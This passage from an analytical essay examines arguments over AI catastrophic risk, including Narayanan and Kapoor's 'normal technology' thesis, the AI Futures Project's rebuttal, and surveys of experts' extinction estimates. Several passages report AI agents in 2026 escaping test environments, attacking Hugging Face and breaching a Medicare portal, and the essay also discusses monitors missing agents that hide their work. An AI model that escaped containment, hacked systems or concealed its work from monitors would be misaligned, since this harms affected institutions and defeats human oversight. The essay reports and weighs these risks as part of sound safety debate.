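Sienicki and Sienicki are also careful about the claim that safeguards are falling behind. They write the gap between capability and control as

*G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)*

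where C_AI is how much AI systems can do that has serious consequences, C_control is how well people can understand, monitor and stop them, and t is time. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens. But a river can rise by a metre while the town raises its flood wall by ten centimetres, and the town will stay dry if the wall was four metres above the water to begin with. The town may also be flooded already while the wall and the river rise at the same speed. Nobody has a common scale for capability and control, so the equation is a way of thinking about the problem and can't show how high the water is.

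Vermeer does not think the risk justifies shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits highly. He would reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases and monitor more closely for new diseases, which would all help whether or not AI was the cause. He also supports investing in AI safety research, even for people who doubt that AI could cause extinction, because it also reduces smaller and more certain harms.

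### Probabilities without a track record

Vermeer's team chose to study scenarios partly because they doubted the value of probability estimates. Pinker, quoted by Robbins, calls such estimates "moods with decimal points".

An insurer can put the annual chance of a house fire at 0.3% because it has records of many thousands of houses. This is a *base rate*, the frequency of an event among similar cases. Nobody has records of civilisations that built superintelligence, or a validated model of the process, so forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their estimates differ widely. Vermeer says forecasters often put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0–10%. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs a nonprofit that warns about AI, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

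Some of the disagreement about the risks comes from the word "doom". The essay *varieties of doom* argues that the word creates an illusion of agreement because it covers several outcomes, some less bad than death and some worse.

Only some of the estimates can be tested over time. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of disaster at 20% every year and another puts it at 1%. Someone who starts out thinking each equally likely to be right should give the first forecaster about a 45% chance of being right after one year without a disaster, and about 26% after five. Discrediting the higher estimate would take a long time, and if it is right, a disaster may happen first.

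Years without a disaster are also weak evidence against a forecast of a later one. Pinker notes that *AI 2027* called 2027 the single most likely year, which was about six weeks away when he wrote. He acknowledges that its median forecasts were later. The scenario puts the killing in mid-2030, so an uneventful 2027 would not refute it.

People who defend the estimates reply that we sometimes have to decide without a base rate. If a volcano with no recorded eruption starts to shake, the mayor of the town below has to decide whether to evacuate. A mayor who refuses to name a probability still has to choose, and staying makes sense only if the danger is low enough.

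A mayor deciding whether to evacuate a town doesn't need a precise estimate of the danger, only to know whether it is high enough to justify evacuating. The same is true of AI. A precaution that takes little effort, such as monitoring agents during tests, is worthwhile even if the risk is tiny. A long halt to all AI development needs a much larger risk to justify it, so the difference between 0.1% and 10% matters a great deal there. The critics are therefore right that risk estimates alone cannot justify highly disruptive policies, but this is not a good argument against precautions that take little effort.

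The reply can also be used to justify spending on any imagined disaster, since anyone can give one a 1% chance and demand money to prevent it. The volcano is different because the ground is shaking. For AI, the equivalent would be evidence about the stages that come before a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate a probability of extinction and propose looking for intermediate quantities that researchers can measure. One candidate might be how long companies take to notice that an agent has left its test environment, which in 2026 was sometimes months.

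### Are people the real danger?

Some critics think the danger comes from the people who use AI. They expect criminals to steal with it and careless companies to connect it to things they shouldn't, but they don't think AI has plans of its own. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, says it is "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI systems will "come alive", realise that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity. He wants the public to concentrate on obvious, near-term risks, he tells Lehmann (2026) in the interview *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, also considers the real danger mundane, and cites an OpenAI agent that breached a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people.

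Kaplan argues against the fear that a machine will become conscious and resentful. The argument for safety doesn't depend on that fear, since a faulty autopilot can crash an aeroplane without being conscious or resentful. Kaplan himself considers agents a different matter from chatbots, which he compares to a dog that can bark but can't bite.

It is also hard to blame only the users when an agent does something nobody asked for, as in the break-ins of 2026. A company that had prepared only for malicious users would have been unprepared for those break-ins.

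Misuse alone might be enough for a catastrophe. The first of Vermeer's four requirements is the objective of causing extinction, which a person could supply. Someone who wanted to start a pandemic would need an AI that gave competent help with the biology, but the AI would not need goals of its own. If misuse is the larger danger, that changes how a safety budget should be divided, with more going to measures such as screening orders for dangerous materials and less to studying models' goals.

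### Who benefits from the story?

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry itself imposed the story of extinction on the public. He thinks technology companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand. In his account, the myth implies that anything such geniuses invent must be terribly dangerous, and journalists assume that the people who build it know best. He thinks the companies have been so successful that they now seem to believe the myth themselves, and he does not accuse them all of lying.

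Paris Marx, who writes about the technology industry from the left, has called the AI apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that hypes AI companies' products and plays down more ordinary harms. Some critics suspect *regulatory capture*, with established companies encouraging rules that only they can afford to follow.

A motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Suppose a heating engineer tells a family that their boiler is leaking carbon monoxide and offers to replace it for €3,000. His profit has no effect on whether there is a leak. But if he would say the same about a sound boiler, his word is no evidence either way. The family needs to ask an engineer who doesn't sell boilers, or buy an alarm.

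Alexander cites people who have less financial reason to overstate the risks. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. Dario Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

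This is strong evidence against a plot. Amodei can hardly have invented the danger in 2013 to sell a product his company released a decade later. It is weaker evidence that the danger is real, because giving up $2 million shows sincerity, and sincere people are often wrong. Marcus notes that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, is well placed to report what his former colleagues believe, but that some of what he says about the future is speculation.

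Alexander also makes the people he cites sound more independent than they are. He says that neither Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, yet Hinton worked at Google until he resigned. Paul Christiano, whom Alexander lists among those who left the companies, is now on OpenAI's board. Agreement among a hundred people who read the same books and talked to one another is also weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred who reached their opinions separately. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) describes a community devoted to clear thinking that "incubated salvation stories" and whose alumni are now asking the public to trust them about AI. The survey is better in this respect because it reached well beyond that community, though the same news coverage may have influenced the academics who responded.

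Financial interest can also encourage people to play the danger down. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried, but Alexander points out that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his shares should discount LeCun's reassurance for the same reason, so looking at financial motives does little to settle whether the risks are overstated.

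When a warning comes from someone who stands to profit from it, the best way to check it is with an independent test. No such test exists for the risk of extinction, but outsiders can test some of the steps that might lead to it, for example by checking whether a monitor catches an agent that is hiding its work.

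## The objection that the concern is premature or distracts from present harms

Some people accept that AI could one day cause a catastrophe but think it is too early to put safety first. Others object that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Neither objection is about how large the risk is, and either could be right without the other.

Suppose a town council learns that the river will probably flood in about 30 years. One councillor wants to wait for a better forecast before building a wall. Another wants the council to repair a water main that is making people ill now. If the wall would take 25 years to build, the council can't wait long for a better forecast, but the water main may still need to come first.

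Both complaints are objections to step 5 of the argument, which gives safety priority over other AI problems. The complaint about timing also applies to step 3, because safeguards that now lag behind might catch up before anyone depends on them.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known case for patience is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades and think people can stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

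Their main reason is that a technology affects society in stages, each with its own speed limit. *Invention* produces a new method, such as the language model. *Innovation* turns the method into products. People then *adopt* the products, and eventually organisations and laws *adapt* to them. Narayanan illustrates these stages with software in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay. Language models led to AI code editors, which let individuals make simple apps, and the last stage might be software tailored to each person.

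Suppose a model that reads heart scans better than any cardiologist appears tomorrow. A company might need two years to turn it into a reliable product. Hospitals might then need another ten to retrain their staff and settle who is liable for a missed diagnosis, and a better model would do little to shorten that.

Caution further slows adoption in risky work. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. The essay also describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

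In September 2025 the two authors restated their argument in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, so institutions have many chances to shape the outcome and needn't worry so much about how fast capabilities improve. When critics asked what the world would look like in 2027, the authors answered that it would be much like 2025.

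Narayanan and Kapoor didn't mean that AI would be harmless or predictable. In the guide, they say that the harm chatbots did by flattering some users surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened. They therefore favour *resilience*, the ability to cope with surprises, over trying to predict and prevent every harm.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

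The AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, disputes six of the essay's claims in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and then to overcome most of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

It first disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. It argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The guide counters that many professional uses are mundane. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% in a year. Surveys that count such different things can't settle the dispute, and a tool can reach most of a profession while changing few of its decisions.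 Average adoption may hardly matter for loss of control, since the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents required only one adopter, the company that built them.

The essay also argues that there are limits to how fast progress can happen. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because developers had to expand their road tests cautiously. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in months, so the limit depends on how much a learner gets from each hour of practice. The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager already has 16 years' experience of moving around in the world, but it does show that learning to drive doesn't have to take two decades.

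Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, partly because intelligence has no single scale. The AI Futures Project answers that size has no single scale either, yet a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Narayanan and Kapoor's more useful claim is their prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. The guide replies that human ability includes the use of tools, so better AI can improve the human teams too. That makes the prediction harder to test, because the teams may be using much the same AI they are competing against.

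The disagreement about control has the clearest practical consequences. The essay argues that people can limit what AI does without first aligning it, just as email filters protect people from phishing better than restrictions on writing emails would. The AI Futures Project agrees that such control can work for early systems and buy time, but points out that a spy agency with excellent computer security still has to worry about whether its employees work for the enemy.

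Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They put nuclear war in a different category because observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project rejects this distinction and replies that being unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as if it were safe. It notes that in early March 2020 some people discounted the danger of a Covid pandemic because the forecasts relied on unproven assumptions. One example chosen with hindsight proves little, but the asteroid example supports the same reply, because astronomers responded to a speculative risk by measuring it more carefully.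 Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also makes reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy.

Finally, the essay declines to plan for what comes after the world it describes, since nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have planned for electricity. The AI Futures Project instead compares the problem to antibiotic resistance, which would be less serious if earlier generations had prescribed more carefully. Unlike electricity, resistance was foreseeable. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned of it in 1945, when the drug was new. Safety researchers have described misaligned agents in some detail, so their warnings are more like Fleming's than like an attempt to imagine electricity in 1780, though they could still be wrong.

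### What the two authors changed in 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed their position in September 2026, after the break-ins, and identified several mistakes. They had paid too little attention to risks that arise while developers are building and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed the jaggedness of AI, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve in areas such as hacking.

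The mistake about testing damages their central argument. They told readers to worry less about the speed of progress because harm comes with deployment. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer or regulator could slow them down. The same could happen with any dangerous skill that a model can use from its developer's own computers, though not with a skill like reading heart scans, which has no effect until a hospital uses it.

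They also became less confident about controlling AI. In 2025 they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it didn't seem "particularly hard", but a year later they called it an unsolved problem. They now want urgent action against AI hacking. They also want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, as a main way to control the pace of frontier AI development.

They think the incidents support their claim of *continuity*, that AI changes gradually enough for people to notice problems while they are still small, and they point to the fierce public reaction. They also credit the safety community with keeping up pressure on companies, so the early warning worked partly because some people were already working on safety before it came.

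Gradual change can also be too fast. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on gradual progress, stresses that "continuity does not imply safety". The AI Futures Project makes the same point by noting that Mount Everest's slopes are continuous, but few people would want to ski down them.

### Will there be time to act later?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the case for intervening later.

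1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy and let it reach dangerous weapons.
2. People can intervene at each checkpoint.
3. They can therefore prevent a catastrophe by making the right decisions along the way.

In *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two co-authors argued that a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity because it would depend on people for energy and computer chips. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice a dangerous AI and turn it off, but by 2023 he was warning of existential risk, mainly from misuse.

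Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would work after a superintelligence exists, because it could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems and copy itself to other computers. This reply is partly true by definition, because they define a superintelligence as far better than people at almost everything. A critic who expects uneven progress can answer that people would first meet systems brilliant at hacking but poor at running a power station.

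Their doubts about earlier checkpoints are more convincing. To stop in time, people have to recognise that a model is dangerous and then agree not to build it. New abilities can be hard to predict, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the danger. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. (Uuk works for the institute, but the fact is not in dispute.)

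The events of 2026 were a small test of Schmidt's question. People shut the agents out once they understood what was happening, but an early sign of trouble at OpenAI hadn't reached those who needed to know, so noticing the agents was harder than turning them off. Companies have also stopped voluntarily at some checkpoints, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

How much time a warning gives depends on how far away the danger is and how fast AI is improving. If ability doubles at regular intervals, then

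*time left = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level ÷ level at the warning)*

Suppose agents become dangerous when they are 16 times as capable as they were at the first clear warning, which takes four doublings. If capability doubles every six months, people have two years to respond, and if it doubles every three months, they have one. A law that takes 18 months to pass and enforce would be in time in the first case and six months late in the second, even though progress is smooth in both. Nobody can measure capability on such a scale, but the example shows why the possibility of AI speeding up its own development matters so much to anyone who would prefer to wait.

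Some preparations also lose their value if they come late. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Emergency plans can help when recovery is possible, but when it isn't, people have to reduce in advance what an AI could attack. A government might write an emergency plan in a few months, but replacing insecure software in hospitals and power stations could take many years. It is therefore more reasonable to put off writing the plan than to put off replacing the software.

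### How the predictions have fared

In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report found that AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. Companies regained control of their agents in the incidents that followed, so those incidents don't refute the finding, but they did provide evidence from outside the laboratory.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a five-level warning scale for describing the change. Level 0 means there are no signs of trouble. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same problem. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* rates the 2026 incidents at Level 2. Since the scale has two higher levels, this rating supports preparation more clearly than it supports alarm.

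Evidence about ordinary work gives more support to the view that the concern is premature. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). No model met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

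This is one organisation's work, and its standard may be unusually high. The work still supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether a product is useful. It is less reassuring about safety, because an agent that writes mediocre research reports may still be excellent at breaking into computers.

The evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is mixed. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had found no significant acceleration in its AI progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet in an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive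 self-improvement a major factor in recent gains.

These statements don't have to contradict each other. If new ideas become harder to find each year, AI could be contributing a great deal while overall progress stays steady. But executives have reasons to describe the same work differently to different audiences. The measured pace matters more for timing than the label, and in October Google DeepMind's own measure showed no acceleration. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, by contrast, says that AI progress has been much faster since the summer, mainly because AI helps to build its successors.

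*AI 2027* deserves the same scrutiny. In its scenario, AI assistants speed up algorithmic research at the leading company by 50% by early 2026. Google DeepMind's October finding doesn't fit that figure well, though another company might have seen a larger effect. The scenario was too slow on government contracts. It had the US Defense Department signing contracts with leading AI companies in late 2026, but the department signed $800 million of them in the summer of 2025.

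The forecast's most important claims are about 2027, so they have not failed yet. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo still expects superintelligence next year. He sees an over 50% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will produce AI more competent than any human expert. His opponent in the debate, Ege Erdil, puts the chance at about 20% and has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Even a 20% chance within about two years is a poor argument for waiting, and Patel reports that the two agreed the difference was not huge, since either figure would justify having a serious plan.

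Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction for 2027 is harder to check. Mathematics already looks very different from 2025, while many hospitals and offices probably don't, and the phrase "much like" could cover both. They acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, but in 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it. Measurements such as Google DeepMind's are therefore a useful test of their view.

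Kokotajlo's longer record suggests that both sides struggle because someone can be right about how capable AI will become and still be wrong about what people will do with it. In a 2021 essay, he predicted what 2026 would look like. According to the guide, his technical predictions were "eerily accurate", but his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded.

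### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

The AI researcher Timnit Gebru argued in 2023 that talk of existential risk was a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and their co-authors also worried that a focus on extinction could keep society from dealing with the disruption AI causes today. Such critics have in mind harms like misinformation, biased decisions and loss of privacy, which affect people now regardless of any later risk to humanity. For example, a faulty screening program can stop a tenant from renting a home.

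The incidents of 2026 revived this objection. Sinha (2026) writes in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that safety concerns "completely hijacked" public and policy discussion in September, and that this has happened at least once a year since the pause letter of 2023. In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Grossman (2026) describes AI's problems as "widespread and multiplying" but thinks none of them involves a "digital demon" that kills everyone.

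Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into four supposed effects of talking about existential risk: it attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. They find little evidence that such talk has any of these effects. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the nearly eightfold rise in generative AI investment in 2023, to $25.2 billion. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right.

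Their evidence is suggestive at best. One governor's decisions can't show what he would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction, and the political climate has changed since 2024. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased material from training data may reduce discrimination but do little to prevent loss of control, so a developer with one spare team has to choose which problem to work on.

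Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect on the public directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or its possible benefits. The researchers then asked them about a range of risks.

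The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Because Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of news coverage and opinion polls. Overall, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

But the experiments measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines, so they couldn't show the effect of years of such coverage. A person can be very worried about both deepfakes and extinction, but a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings has to divide those days between them, and a research funder has to divide its money. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against distraction in public opinion, but weak evidence about whether legislatures, newspapers and research funders are distracted.

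Research figures don't suggest that safety has crowded out other work. The AI Futures Project says papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. It also thinks Microsoft alone has more researchers on bias, privacy and fairness than all companies together have on alignment, though this relies on rough projections made in 2022. These figures for 2025 don't show whether present harms would have received even more attention without the talk of extinction, or whether either subject gets enough.

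Some policies would help with both present harms and future risks. Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project all support transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting. A reporting rule could uncover an agent that has escaped from a test as well as a program that unfairly rejects tenants. The two concerns compete more for attention when a policy addresses only one of them, as a limit on training very large models does.

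### What delay would cost

Slowing AI could postpone new medicines and other benefits. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption is slow, the loss from a short delay in new models could be fairly small. A hospital that needs until 2035 to learn to use the models of 2026 would hardly notice if the next ones came a year late. The loss would be larger if the AI Futures Project is right that powerful AI could transform society quickly, but then the danger would arrive quickly too. The loss would be largest in fields such as mathematics, where people can use a better model almost immediately.

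Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about who would gain power. They argue that *nonproliferation*, keeping powerful AI in a few hands, would concentrate the market and make society less resilient. If every hospital relied on one of two approved models, a flaw in one could affect half of them. The AI Futures Project replies that it doesn't want to ban open models while leaving large companies alone. It expects large companies to reach dangerous capabilities first, and thinks restricting those companies could even help open models compete.

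Whether safety rules concentrate power depends on how governments write them. A safety audit that costs €50 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns €50 billion, but would bankrupt a start-up that earns €20 million. Requiring audits only for the most powerful models would spare most start-ups. A government could still block models for political reasons, so courts would need to review any decision to block one. Rapid AI development can also concentrate power, since the first company whose AI greatly accelerates its own research might leave every rival behind.

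Delay could leave defenders worse off as well. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. This is a good reason to let defenders keep using the best models to repair software, but a weaker one to oppose an agreement that would slow attackers too, if governments could verify compliance.

A pause could also come too early to do much good. The debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil is subtitled with a quotation, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." If public support for a pause lasts only a year, a government that pauses before researchers know what to test may have lost that support by the time they do. But support that arrives after a disaster may come too late, so governments could use the time before a pause to train inspectors and agree on what would trigger one.

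## How AI researchers and other experts rank the risks

Both sides of the argument cite surveys of experts, but the results seem to conflict. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at University College London, found that only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the typical researcher put the chance of human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 5%. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

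These results mostly fit together, because each team asked different people a different question. The table compares the three surveys with a smaller poll of people who lead or influence work on AI safety, who answered it before a summit on existential risk. (The median is the middle answer, with half the answers above it and half below.)

| Survey | When | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
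| University College London | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers, 4.3% of those invited | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk and 4.0% alignment and control |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading conferences and journals, 15% of those invited | The probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5% |
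| Delphi study | September–November 2025 | 272 specialists in AI risk; 20% of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track took part | How likely each of 24 risks is to do catastrophic harm within five years | 10% or more for 18 of the 24 |
| Safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 people attending the summit who agreed to share their answers | The probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |

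### One greatest worry

O'Donovan's team in London received 3,718 written answers to its question and sorted them by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). The team calls the 3% figure a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks.

But asking researchers for their greatest worry doesn't show how likely they think the other dangers are. A researcher might see a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century and be almost certain that fake videos will mislead voters at the next election. She may well name misinformation as her greatest worry, because she expects it soon and has already seen some of it, but still answer 5% when asked for the probability of extinction. If every AI researcher answered as she does, the London team would find nobody who named existential risk, and AI Impacts would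 still get a median of 5%.

Extinction would be the larger expected loss, but people don't usually decide what to worry about by multiplying probabilities by deaths, so she isn't being inconsistent.

In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of the respondents who rated 11 possible scenarios thought the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, more than for any other scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%.

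The London figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. One person wrote that AGI was approaching "but we are not ready in terms of safety", and the team filed this under "safety", separately from existential risk. Together, existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety and disempowerment make up to 12%, which is more than malicious use alone. (The total may be lower, since one answer could go into as many as three categories.) But nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so researchers worried more about what people do with AI than about AI escaping control.

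Karanam says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that she sorted most of the answers, and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. She adds that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI.

The London survey is good evidence that extinction isn't most researchers' main worry. But it doesn't show that they rank safety low, because malicious use is also a safety problem under the definition used here.

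### How firm is the 5%?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run its survey four times since 2016. In 2023 it randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The first covered extinction or similar disempowerment from any future advances in AI, and the median estimate was 5%. The second covered only cases in which people could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The third was like the first but limited to the next 100 years, and the median was again 5%.

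The second answer is odd because extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it can't be more likely than AI-caused extinction overall. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the difference suggests that the words "inability to control" made the danger easier to imagine.

The way a survey asks about risk can greatly change the answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which people asked for a percentage put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%. Others saw examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

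Those respondents were college graduates, not AI researchers. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, doubts that her respondents wrote 5% when they meant a tiny fraction of 1%. She argues in *FAQ* that people who meant that would more naturally have entered 0% or 1%. She adds that the researchers who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. This is a good reason not to read 5% as practically zero, but a typical researcher's true opinion could still be 2% or 10%.

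Other critics object to the whole approach. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says he declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Critics also noted that AI Impacts had received money from groups that support campaigns about existential risk.

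Dietterich's point about assumptions applies only to the question on the long-run effects of such machines. The three versions of the extinction question did not include the assumption, and their answers were about the same, so the assumption can't explain the 5%. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer, because someone who has to describe how a disaster would happen may notice gaps in the story and lower their estimate, or may think of a route they had overlooked and raise it.

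The funding would matter most if it had attracted people who were already worried. Grace replies that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", that respondents were offered payment, and that about 95% of those who started finished. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among people who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so worried enthusiasts alone can't have produced that figure.

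The survey could also have missed people like Dietterich, who think the questions are misguided. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that they might be 10% of non-respondents, or about 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and the other non-respondents would have answered like the respondents, the share of researchers at 5% or more would fall from 58% to about 53%, and the median would stay at 5%. The median would drop below 5% only if the objectors made up more than about 16% of non-respondents, which is possible because nobody has measured their number properly.

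Grace concedes that it isn't clear how much of the 5% probability is for literal extinction, because the question also covers permanent disempowerment and some respondents wrote about that kind of outcome instead. News reports of a 5% chance that AI could "wipe out humanity" therefore went beyond what most respondents had said.

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon". The 2024 survey that Scott Alexander cited against Pinker is probably this one, because it asked about the same outcome. More than half of its respondents gave that outcome at least a 10% chance. This may not reflect a change in opinion, since 51% gave at least a 10% chance in 2023, when the question was about losing control.

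### What counts as a catastrophe

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds. After each round, they see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about, assuming that companies and governments took no additional precautions.

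The experts gave dangerous capabilities the highest probability of catastrophe, 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% and the concentration of power at 18.0%. When they assumed that companies and governments would take practical, cost-effective precautions, the first two figures fell to about 12%, but all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

These numbers are much higher than the 5% for extinction at any time in the future, but the experts were judging a much smaller disaster. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than 1 million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. US agencies value a life at $10 million, which makes 1 million deaths equivalent to $10 trillion, or 100 times the financial threshold. An expert who expected a very expensive series of computer crimes but no mass deaths could therefore still report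 a high chance of catastrophe.

Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a trial run, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. A "catastrophe" under this definition could still be fairly ordinary. Losses from internet crime reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and at that rate they would reach about $100 billion over five years in the United States alone. AI was responsible for only part of those losses, though, and the experts may have had single events in mind instead of a running total.

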